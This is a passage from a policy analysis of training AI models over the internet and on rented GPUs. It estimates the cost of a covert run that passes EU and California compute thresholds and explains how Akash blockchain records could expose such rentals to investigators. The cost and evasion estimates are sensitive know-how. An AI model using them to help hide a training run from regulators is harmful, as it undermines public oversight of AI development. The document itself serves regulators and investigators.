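Sites can also send less in each exchange, for example by rounding the numbers. Sending 8 bits per parameter instead of 32 cuts the traffic to a quarter, and 4 bits cuts it to an eighth. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, combined 8-bit numbers with an exchange every 100 steps, which together cut traffic by a factor of 400. To limit the information lost to rounding, they rounded the numbers only for sending and did the additions at full precision.

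Another way is to send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest from each block. Each of the 64 took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position in the block, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times.

Each site recorded what it had not sent and added 95% of that to the next round's changes, so it eventually sent small changes that kept recurring. With this compression and an exchange every 30 steps, the uploads in Epoch AI's example would take about seven months in total at 60 megabits a second.

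Downloads are a bigger problem than uploads with this method, because every site must fetch the changes from all the others. In Covenant-72B, a participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes per round and, with 20 participants, downloaded about 37. Lidin and colleagues report that an exchange took 70 seconds on average, on connections that downloaded at no more than 500 megabits a second. At that speed, downloading 37 gigabytes would take about ten minutes. The reported time would be consistent with the speed limit if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, since the download would then take about 75 seconds. Each site would then have needed about 4 gigabits a second, which is normal for a data centre but not for a home.

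### Exchanging while computing

Sites can keep training while they exchange data. In a version called Streaming DiLoCo, they divide the model into fragments and exchange one fragment at a time in the background, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once. However, each update arrives a few steps late. Epoch AI estimates that this method, together with 4-bit numbers, reduces the necessary bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary training.

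The sites still have to keep pace with each other, which is difficult when their machines run at different speeds. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A site that fails can rejoin later.

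Google's researchers tested this with 1.2 million simulated chips, each of which failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that drops failed machines and carries on. A model with 5 billion parameters scored about the same on text and image tests when trained with either method.

Another experiment used two generations of Google's own chips, and the slowest sites ran 18% slower than the fastest. When every site waited for the others, the system did useful work 84% of the time. When the central program did not wait for any site, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting just long enough for most sites to report restored nearly all the lost quality without leaving any chips idle. Marketplace hardware is usually mixed, so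 this result matters more to a renter than the simulated failures do.

Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It notes that existing internet links between data centres can provide roughly this speed.

### Splitting the model across sites

With the methods above, every site needs a full copy of the model. Alternatively, each site can hold only a few of the model's layers, the stages through which it processes text. The first site sends its results to the second, and so on to the last, and the corrections then travel back along the same route. This way, a single gaming card can help train a model far too large for its memory.

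Sites have to send data for every small batch of text, rather than once every few hundred steps, so the connection is in constant use. Two things make this manageable. As models grow, the computing at each site increases faster than the data it must send, a result that *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) cites from earlier work. The data can also be compressed. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a run in which compression reduced each transfer from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes.

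The main drawback is complexity. Training stops if every machine holding a particular stage fails, so a developer needs spare copies of each stage. Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B, ran about 750 smaller experiments beforehand, and its first public attempt, in June 2025, failed almost immediately because of overload and attacks.

### Reinforcement learning

Much of the training of recent models happens after they have learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. The machines that do this only have to receive new versions of the model from time to time and send back text, and they don't need to exchange gradients.

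*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used this approach to train a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network that anyone could join. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated text and together did four times as much computing as the machines that adjusted the parameters, so about 80% of the computing needed no fast links. Generating text also takes less memory than training. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100.

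The text comes from a slightly outdated version of the model, often two to five steps behind, and some of it is useless for training. The greater limitation is that the developer must start from a trained model. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which anyone can download. A covert developer could do the same, but building a new model from scratch would still require solving the problem of exchanging updates. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* treats training from scratch as the harder case even for the largest companies, which can link their data centres with dedicated fibre.

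### What the public runs achieved

The table lists the main runs. Consilience came from Psyche, the volunteer network described earlier, and Pluralis-8B from the company Pluralis Research. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. Lidin and colleagues gave each model the same test to get the MMLU scores. The FLOP figures, except INTELLECT-1's, come from the rule of thumb given earlier.

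| Run | Parameters | Pieces of text | Machines | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s from 30 providers | 6 × 10^22 | MMLU 32.7% |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | More than 800 machines | No figure | Completed |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10^23 | MMLU 24.2% |
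| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants at once, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10^23 | MMLU 67.1% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, longest test (2026) | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 8 groups of Google chips | 3 × 10^22 | Matched ordinary training |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s | 7 × 10^20 | Stopped after two days |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10^22 | Close to ordinary training |

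Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training over the internet can produce a good model. The closest comparison is K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one data centre with about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven tests, including MMLU, and lost narrowly on most of the others. But the two models were trained on different data, so better data could have made up for any quality lost by training over the internet. Both are also far behind today's best models, which were trained with much more computing.

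Pluralis-8B allows a fairer comparison, because Avraham and colleagues also trained a reference model in the ordinary way. The reference model's results were only slightly better. The internet run achieved 63% of the efficiency of an H100 data centre, even though 669 machines joined and 607 left during its 40 days. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs.

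FLOP alone is a poor measure of a run's success. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, yet its MMLU score was no better than guessing. Covenant-72B's organisers had fewer participants than planned, so they had to extend the training schedule, and they adjusted OuterOpt when progress began to stall. A covert developer would probably need skilled staff and several trial runs to train a model successfully this way.

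Distance slowed the runs less than one might expect. INTELLECT-1's servers trained separately for 38 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange took 103 seconds within the United States, 382 seconds when Europe was included and 469 seconds worldwide, so the GPUs were computing 96% of the time within the United States and 83% worldwide. For Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, the figure was 94.5%.

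The Covenant-72B training run was small by data-centre standards. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, for a total of at least 135 chips. The length of each round and the amount of text processed imply a speed of roughly 7 × 10^16 operations per second, about what 170 H100s deliver in a well-run data centre. This is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for Templar, the network that trained the model. Epoch AI's figure may include machines whose work did not go into the model.

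Some projects have announced models with more parameters than Covenant-72B, but the computing needed for training also depends on the amount of text. Orion-100B used about one seven-hundredth as much computing as Covenant-72B, despite having more parameters, because it was trained on far less text. 0G, a company with its own blockchain, reports 107 billion parameters for its system DiLoCoX, but describes it as a general training framework. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a plan to train a much larger model on the sub-network that produced Covenant-72B.

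Slow connections do not seem to have kept these runs small. INTELLECT-1 used only two of the remedies, fewer exchanges and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculated that using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times larger. A larger model also needs more text, so the run would use 64 times as much computing, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Exchanging in the background could quadruple the total to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Covenant-72B has since confirmed the estimate for model size, but nobody has shown that the methods work together at these larger amounts of computing.

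### The penalty for using more sites

The quality of a model trained with DiLoCo depends on how many separate copies the sites train. Charles and colleagues measured this by training models of several sizes with one, two, four and eight copies. The table shows the difference in loss, a measure of a model's errors in predicting text, between DiLoCo and ordinary training on the same amount of text. A positive number means the DiLoCo model was worse.

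| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These differences look small, but it takes a lot of extra computing to reduce loss even slightly. Charles and colleagues summarised their results in a formula, where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and M the number of copies:

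L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To get the same loss with eight copies as with one, the number of parameters, N, must grow by a factor of 8^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about 1.28. Because the amount of training text grew in step with the number of parameters, total computation grows by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6. Epoch AI estimates this factor at about 1.5. The results for the 2.4-billion-parameter model alone imply about 1.35, which fits the pattern that the increase is smaller for larger models.

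If every eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, then 40 copies would need about twice as much computing as one, and 10,000 copies about six times as much. Epoch AI gives the sixfold figure as a naive estimate. It extrapolates from eight copies to more than a thousand times as many, and the results for eight copies only cover models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.

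Later runs went a little further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* matched ordinary training with eight copies of a 9-billion-parameter model. It also trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four copies, at times adding up to twelve more, and the model's scores showed no clear drop. Google used an improved way of averaging, so the older estimate of the penalty may be too pessimistic. Covenant-72B used up to 20 copies, but nobody trained the same model in a single data centre for comparison. Cruz argues that adding copies brings little benefit beyond a couple of dozen, although Macrocosmos sells the rival approach of splitting the model.

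The penalty depends on the number of copies, not the number of chips. A renter with 320 H100s in one building can train a single copy with no penalty. If the same chips were spread across five buildings, the penalty would be about 1.4, and across 40 separate servers it would be about 2. An investigator should therefore want to know how many sites a renter uses, as well as how many GPUs.

### One customer renting every machine

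Most of these projects accepted machines from people who didn't know each other, and they worked hard to catch cheats. In Covenant-72B, a program scored each participant's changes by testing whether they improved the model, and looked for signs that people had copied one another. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, but the system used the work of only 16.9 of them. Someone who rents all the machines and controls their software can skip most of these checks and use nearly all the work, but still has to make sure the hardware is what the provider claims.

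Orion-100B is the closest public example to a single customer renting from several providers. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100s individually, at about $1.25 an hour each, in five American data centres. The typical machine could upload 856 megabits a second and download 1,322. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages, with three copies of each. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one data centre. It also spent 18% of its time exchanging updates, which the 65% does not seem to include, so the overall speed was probably closer to 53%. Cruz expects less frequent exchanges to recover most of the lost time. The run lasted only two days, so it is weak evidence that such an arrangement could keep running for three months.

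Keeping GPUs running reliably is harder for a renter than for a company with its own data centre. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one for every 2,100 GPU-days. At that rate, the 3,200 H100s needed to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would have an interruption about every 16 hours. Machines from many small providers would probably fail more often, and their owners can also withdraw them.

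Low-communication training tolerates occasional failures well, but is less able to handle many machines disappearing together. INTELLECT-1 once lost 4 of its 12 servers at once, and its organisers went back to a saved copy of the model. In tests on a model with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that quality fell when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system had removed the failed machines. In the same tests, having some machines ten times faster than others did little harm.

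Providers could also expose a covert developer. With DiLoCo, each provider's machine holds a complete copy of the model, which the owner may be able to inspect or copy. This doesn't matter to a project that intends to publish its model. If the model is split, each machine holds only a part, and Pluralis designed its system so that no participant ever has the whole. But a provider can still notice that a customer has kept a machine fully occupied for weeks and is exchanging large amounts of data with other sites.

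The public projects also relied on ordinary technology companies to connect their machines. Participants in Covenant-72B exchanged their changes to the model through Cloudflare storage accounts, and INTELLECT-1's servers communicated over a private network from Tailscale. A private run might use different services, but if it used any like these, an investigator could also ask the companies providing them for information.

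### Clusters with fast internal links

A renter who can get a whole cluster in one building needs none of these methods. The Brisbane servers were set up this way, and io.net's clusters and Aethir's data-centre machines come closer to it than the machines on Akash do. Renters can also use fast links within each cluster and low-communication training between a handful of clusters. Covenant-72B did this on a small scale, with eight closely linked GPUs at each participant's site.

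A "cluster" listed on a marketplace does not necessarily have fast links. An analyst should find out how many chips are in one building and how fast the links are, both between the servers and from the building to the outside. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), which rates GPU cloud companies, tests networking separately from computing and storage.

These clusters are also hard to get. The shortage of early 2026 had not eased by September, when Nanos and colleagues wrote that the supply of GPUs had "gone to zero". The shortage pushes a renter towards more and smaller sites, which raises the penalty and involves more providers.

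## How large a hidden run could be and what it would cost

At November 2026 prices, a developer could match an ordinary 10^24 FLOP training run by renting roughly 440 H100s for 100 days, which would cost about $3 million. Matching a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 6,600 H100s and $47 million. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would take about 112,000 H100s and $800 million.

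### The formula

The bill is the number of GPU-hours times the hourly price, and

GPU-hours = (training FLOP × distribution penalty) ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600).

The numerator is the total number of operations in the training run, including the extra operations needed because the sites train separately. The denominator is the number of operations one chip performs in an hour, which is its peak speed in operations per second, times the fraction of that speed it sustains, times 3,600 seconds.

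The estimates assume an H100 with a top speed of 990 trillion (about 10^15) operations per second, 40% utilisation and a run of 100 days, or 2,400 hours. If each site trains one copy of the model, the penalty is multiplied by 1.5 for every eightfold rise in the number of sites. It is 1.5 for 8 sites and, by extrapolation, 2.25 for 64 and about 3.8 for 1,000.

For the smallest run,

(10^24 × 1.5) ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1.05 million GPU-hours,

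and dividing by 2,400 hours gives about 440 chips.

| Equivalent ordinary run | Sites | Penalty | GPU-hours | H100s for 100 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 8 | 1.5 | 1.05 million | 440 | $2 million | $3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 64 | 2.25 | 16 million | 6,600 | $32 million | $47 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 3.8 | 270 million | 112,000 | $540 million | $800 million |

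The first column describes the quality of the resulting model, but the thresholds apply to the operations actually performed, which the penalty increases. The 64-site run performs 2.25 × 10^25 operations to produce a model about as good as a data centre could make with 10^25. It would therefore pass the EU threshold after about 44 days, when its model would still be well short of what a data centre could make with the same amount of computing.

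A longer run needs fewer chips at once but costs the same. Over 200 days, the 10^25 run would take 3,300 H100s instead of 6,600.

### How price, penalty and speed change the bill

Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price to rent an H100 in early 2025. By 28 November 2026 the going rate was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Akash was slightly cheaper, with an average of $2.73 on 3 November and bids from $2.04 to $3.16, according to *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide on Akash's website (Narahari, 2026).

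Advertised prices are higher than the prices customers pay. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). A buyer who needed thousands of chips quickly would have little room to bargain and might well pay the advertised rate or more.

Newer chips would raise the bill. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but at $9.52 an hour it costs 3.2 times as much. The same amount of computing therefore costs about 40% more, although the renter needs fewer than half as many chips.

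The next table changes one assumption at a time for the 10^25 run.

| Assumption | H100s for 100 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 64 sites, $2.95 an hour, 40% utilisation | 6,600 | $47 million |
| All chips at one site, so no penalty | 2,900 | $21 million |
| Penalty of 1.35 per eightfold rise in sites | 5,300 | $38 million |
| Penalty of 1.6 per eightfold rise in sites | 7,500 | $53 million |
| Median advertised price, $3.53 | 6,600 | $56 million |
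| Amazon's list price, $6.88 | 6,600 | $109 million |
| Chips working at 53% of data-centre speed | 12,400 | $88 million |

The two alternative penalties come from different readings of the experiments by Charles and colleagues. They change the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run by about a fifth or less. They have a larger effect on a 10^26 FLOP run, which would cost between $560 million and $990 million, because that estimate extrapolates much further beyond the experiments.

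Utilisation could matter more than the penalty, because rented machines in several places may not sustain 40%. The 53% in the last row is the earlier estimate for Orion-100B. Its organisers expected to improve on that speed, so $88 million is probably too high for a team with time to tune its system.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study, Rahman (2026) found that dispersed hardware could exceed existing thresholds, but at steeply rising cost.

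### Costs and risks of renting

For a single run, renting is much cheaper than buying. Narahari prices a server with eight H100s at $250,000 to $320,000. The 55 servers in the smallest case would cost $14 million to $18 million to buy, about five times the rent, not counting power or a building. The buyer would still own the servers afterwards.

A renter can lose machines in the middle of a run. The cheapest machines are "interruptible", meaning the provider can take them back at short notice. Narahari puts their price at about half the usual rate, or $1.60 to $1.80 an hour for an H100. At $1.70, the 10^25 run would cost $27 million instead of $47 million, if the renter could keep it going.

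Epoch AI regards machines that come and go as an engineering problem that good teams can solve. The Pluralis-8B run supports this, since it finished even though 607 machines left along the way. But that project had a steady supply of new volunteers, while a renter who loses an H100 has to find another in a market where almost none are free. If the lost machines made up most of a site, the renter might also have to move that site's copy of the model somewhere else.

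The formula leaves out the cost of storage, data traffic, trial runs, and any work lost between the last saved copy of the model and a failure. If a tenth of the paid GPU-hours produced nothing useful, the bill would rise by 11%.

A large renter would also drive up the price. The calculation for 6,600 chips assumes that renting more chips doesn't raise the price of each one, but the rush to mine Pearl's token raised prices for cheaper cards on Vast.ai within weeks. The $47 million estimate for the 10^25 run is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the $800 million estimate for 10^26 has little meaning as a marketplace price.

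### Compared with the machines on offer

Only the smallest of the three runs looks possible on today's marketplaces, and it would be difficult. Akash had 217 GPUs available around May 2026. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have performed about 7 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. The 80 to 1,000 idle H100s estimated earlier for io.net would perform between 3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24 operations in the same time. The lower part of that range is more realistic now, because the estimate relies partly on figures from early 2025 and the shortage has worsened since then.

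Finding enough chips in one place is another obstacle. The calculation assumes eight sites with about 55 H100s each, but SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even one group of 64 in early 2026. If the renter could get only single servers of eight chips, 440 chips would be spread across 55 sites, and the penalty would be about 2.2 instead of 1.5. The renter would also have to split each copy of a 70-billion-parameter model across several servers.

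The 10^25 run would need 88% of the 7,500 H100-equivalents in the generous count given earlier, which includes machines already in use. The 10^26 run would need 15 times that count. Including Aethir, which the count leaves out, could make the 10^25 run more feasible but would hardly change the feasibility of the 10^26 run.

A broker with its GPUs in one building is a more plausible source for a run near the EU threshold. The roughly 2,400 H100s in Brisbane could have performed about 8 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, with no distribution penalty, for $17 million at the current price. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta, equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s, could have passed 10^25 in about two months. An investigator looking for a run of that size would do better to start with brokers and direct contracts than with the open marketplaces.

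### What 760 H100s can do

The US licensing threshold for remote access by companies from China and other covered countries works out at about 760 H100s. In 100 days, those chips perform

760 × 2,400 hours × 1.43 × 10^18 FLOP per hour ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 2.6 times the limit in the proposed treaty, about a quarter of the EU threshold, and more than five times the computing used to train Covenant-72B. Renting the GPUs would cost about $5.4 million.

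If the 760 chips were spread over eight sites, the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary run of 1.7 × 10^24 operations. The same chips would reach 10^25 operations in a little over a year.

### Compared with the newest models

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's run for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The three runs in the table are 1/500, 1/50 and 1/5 that size. Even a run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer rare. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above that size, and projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

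A model equivalent to 10^25 FLOP would be closer to the leading models of 2023 and 2024. It would have about a third of the computing behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, because Epoch AI inferred it from Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Those comments also give a rough check on the formula. A covert renter would spend a similar sum for less computing.

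The newest models may not be as far ahead in computing as Grok 4 suggests. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites an Anthropic statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases "considerably less". The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the text-prediction stage. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement covers most, not all, of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, so Mythos and Fable, its most capable, may have used more.

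If the typical figure is 10^26 or below, the 10^25 run is within a factor of ten of many current Claude models, and many of those models would fall below California's threshold for a frontier model.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's December 2025 forecast for open projects that pool other people's machines helps show how large training over the internet could become. Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest such runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. The largest conventional runs used roughly 1,000 times as much computing, but that amount was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and Epoch AI estimates that it would close in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

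It may well take longer. Growth of 600,000-fold over five full years is closer to 14 times a year than 20, which would push the date back by a year or more. The latest large run, Covenant-72B in early 2026, also fell well below the trend, using less than twice as much computing as Consilience had in 2025.

The supply of machines sets another limit, which Epoch AI estimated from two comparisons, one of them with Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history. Folding@home simulates proteins and reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. If the volunteers' machines could train a model as fast as they simulated proteins, 100 days at that rate would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Llama 3. Only about 6,100 H100s at 40% utilisation would match that rate, and renting them for 100 days would cost about $43 million.

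The comparison with Bitcoin gives a much higher limit of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the size of Grok 4's training run. Because Bitcoin's mining machines cannot train models, Epoch AI valued the network's equipment at about $30 billion and estimated how much AI computing the same money would buy. Bitcoin shows that a token can attract investment on that scale, but the investors would still need to obtain the AI chips.

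The 30- to 3,000-fold growth that Epoch AI derived from these two cases would allow runs 50 to 5,000 times larger than those of 2025, if they also lasted longer. Epoch AI expected the fast growth to continue for three to six years, but these figures are not quite consistent. At 20-fold growth a year, a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Spread over six years, it would require only about fourfold growth a year, which is slower than the growth of conventional runs. In both cases, the open projects reach their growth limit before they catch up with the conventional runs.

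Epoch AI therefore judged that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest models, but that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade. It also warned that decentralised training limits the reach of regulation if enforcement depends on finding large data centres. A run can exceed a legal threshold even if it is far smaller than the world's largest.

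### Do smaller runs matter more than they used to?

Epoch AI's conclusion is reassuring only if all dangerous models are at the frontier. Training methods keep improving, so a run of 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model today than it did in 2023. Some abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, may be dangerous no matter who else has them. The computing needed to reach such an ability falls every year, and at some point rented machines may be enough.

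backslashN makes this argument about Plan A, a proposal for managing AI development. According to the post, the plan treats it as safe to publish better training methods because authorities would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Anthropic's figures suggest to backslashN that unmonitored computing may soon be enough, or already is.

Some evidence suggests that the amount of computing used to train a model has become a weaker guide to its ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' improved methods.

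But those methods are expensive to develop. Leading companies run many experiments to find out what works before they commit to a long training run, according to Transformer, and the formula above does not include the cost of those experiments. A covert developer would have to pay for its own experiments, rely on published methods or obtain another company's secrets. And 10^26 FLOP, the upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, is still far beyond the marketplaces. The argument is much stronger for models that need 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but it is unclear from Anthropic's phrase "considerably less" how many of its models are in that range.

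Most of the experts interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* were fairly unworried about decentralized training. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the control of AI computing, argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations, so governments would have few companies to watch. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, thought that training such a model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. Covenant-72B has since shown that good models, though not frontier ones, can be trained over the internet. Heim and Pilz's argument still holds for the largest runs but barely applies to a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs only a few hundred chips.

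The same article identified reinforcement learning as the development most likely to change the experts' minds. Scattered GPUs could generate the model's attempts at tasks with little or no penalty for being spread out, but this might still not be cheap. Epoch AI notes that memory speed limits text generation, so each operation takes more GPU time than in ordinary training, and a cost estimate that assumes 40% utilisation would be too low.

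## What the payment records contain

When someone rents GPUs through Akash, anyone can look up the chip model, the number of chips, the price, the provider and the dates, with wallet addresses in place of names. The same rental on Vast.ai would leave at most a purchase of prepaid credit on a public ledger, and only the company would have the details. The other marketplaces reveal more than Vast.ai but less than Akash, and some publish large token flows that have little to do with rentals.

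### One Akash record, field by field

An Akash rental leaves linked entries for the renter's order, the providers' bids and the lease. The bids are the best source of information about the hardware. The table explains the main fields of a bid from November 2023, published in Horn's *Mainnet 8*.

| Field | Value in the bid | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A wallet address ending in "cdu" | Which wallet placed the order |
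| Provider | A wallet address ending in "3el" | Which provider made the offer |
| Deployment number | 13759787 | Which of the renter's jobs this is |
| Group and order numbers | 1 and 1 | Which part of the job, and which request for bids |
| GPU | One Nvidia A100 | Maker, model and number of chips |
| Other hardware | One processor core, 1 GB of memory, 1 GB of storage | The rest of the machine |
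| Price | 1,432.735519 millionths of an AKT per block | Rent for the whole package |
| Created | Block 13759790 | When the provider made the offer |
| Settled | Block 13759932 | When the provider's deposit account was last updated |
| State | Closed | The offer no longer stands |

The bid began and ended within 142 blocks, or about 14 minutes. At 600 blocks an hour, the price was 0.86 AKT an hour. An analyst would need the value of AKT that day to convert this to dollars. The bid was for an A100 with only 1 GB of ordinary memory, so it was more likely a test than serious work.

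The status "closed" doesn't prove that the renter accepted the bid. To confirm that, an investigator has to look for a lease with the same identifiers. The escrow account in the record doesn't prove it either, because it belongs to the provider and held the deposit for the bid. In another bid that Horn published, the corresponding account contains 5 AKT. Anyone estimating customer spending from escrow balances would have to exclude these deposits.

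The lease repeats the identifiers and the price, and adds its state, the block in which it began and, once it is over, the block in which it ended. It does not list the hardware, so the chip model has to come from the bid.

Akash has added several fields since 2023. *Akash Mainnet 14* (Murty, 2025) describes an upgrade on 28 October 2025 that made leases also record why they ended. The same upgrade let any wallet with funds pay into the escrow for somebody else's job, so the wallet that owns a lease may not be the one that paid for it. An investigator should look up both.

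Since June 2026 a lease can also require the provider to give notice, usually between one hour and 30 days, before ending it. According to Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, the lease records the length of the notice, when it began, the deadline and the provider's reason. The lease continues during the notice period, and the renter keeps paying the full price.

### From blocks to GPU-hours

Akash's records count time in blocks. The network reached block 23,939,793 on 28 October 2025, according to Murty, and block 26,063,777 on 23 March 2026, according to Javed (2026), in *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash*. Those dates are 146 days apart, so the average was

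146 × 86,400 ÷ 2,123,984 ≈ 5.94 seconds per block.

The usual figure of six seconds is accurate enough for most purposes, but using it would overstate the length of a 90-day lease by about a day.

Suppose a lease for eight H100s costs 0.036 ACT per block and lasts 436,400 blocks, or 30 days. An outsider could calculate

8 × 436,400 × 5.94 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5,760 GPU-hours

and

0.036 × 436,400 ≈ 15,700 ACT.

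At about a dollar per ACT, the renter pays $2.73 per GPU-hour. This is close to the usual rate for an H100 on Akash, which is some evidence that the provider described the chips correctly. A much lower price would be a reason to doubt the description.

Akash Network's guide *Providers & Leases* gets this conversion wrong. Its table lists a bid of 8,500 millionths of an ACT per block as $9.18 a month, but the formula on the same page gives $3,672.

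Price multiplied by time gives the rent owed. The provider may receive less if the escrow runs out, so an analyst who wants the amount paid should also check the escrow account.

### What outsiders can see, and when

Orders are public as soon as the renter places them. Akash Network's *Bid Engine Service* describes the stream of new orders that providers' software follows, and an investigator could watch the same stream.

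Anyone can search the older records. Akash Network's *queries and transactions* lists commands that show all of a wallet's jobs or all of a provider's leases, with an option to show only active ones. An investigator who knows one provider can find the wallets that rented from it, then look up where else those wallets rented. Block explorers, which are websites for reading a blockchain, are a simpler way to look up individual entries.

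Akash Network's *Akash Roadmap* includes a proposal for reserving computing on the blockchain at a fixed price. If Akash records these reservations as openly as its leases, an outsider could learn of a large rental months before it starts.

The records are less detailed for the early GPU rentals. Before the upgrade of 19 November 2023 that Horn describes, a bid didn't specify the GPU model, so if the renter had asked for either an A100 or an H100, the bid didn't show which one the provider was offering. An H100 is about three times as fast, so an estimate of the computing done could be wrong by about a factor of three.

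According to Daodu, AKT holders will have two years to move their tokens to Solana and won't be able to move them back. Anyone tracing the money will therefore have to match an exit from Akash's blockchain with an arrival on Solana. Akash expects fees for the entire marketplace to cost only 0.075 SOL a day after the marketplace moves too, or about $7 at the price Daodu gives. Fees are therefore unlikely to force Akash to publish less, but the estimate doesn't show which fields it will keep.

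### Akash rentals paid by card

Akash Network's *Console Split* put card payers' share of the money spent through Console at more than 85% in April 2026. That figure excludes renters who deal with Akash's program directly, so their share of spending across the whole marketplace is probably lower.

Card users' leases are still public, because Console creates a wallet for each user and rents the machines from it. According to the roadmap, each user had exactly one such wallet until October 2026, so an outsider could link all of a user's leases without knowing who the user was. A change completed on 27 October was meant to let colleagues share a job and to tie billing to a company instead of a person. A wallet may therefore now represent an organisation.

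The card payment does not appear on the blockchain, which shows only the conversion of AKT to ACT. In Akash Network's design for the payment system, the entry for this conversion has separate fields for the wallet that supplies the AKT and the wallet that receives the credit, plus an optional note, such as an invoice or card receipt number. An investigator could ask the company who uses the wallet and, if the note gives a receipt number, could also ask about that particular payment.

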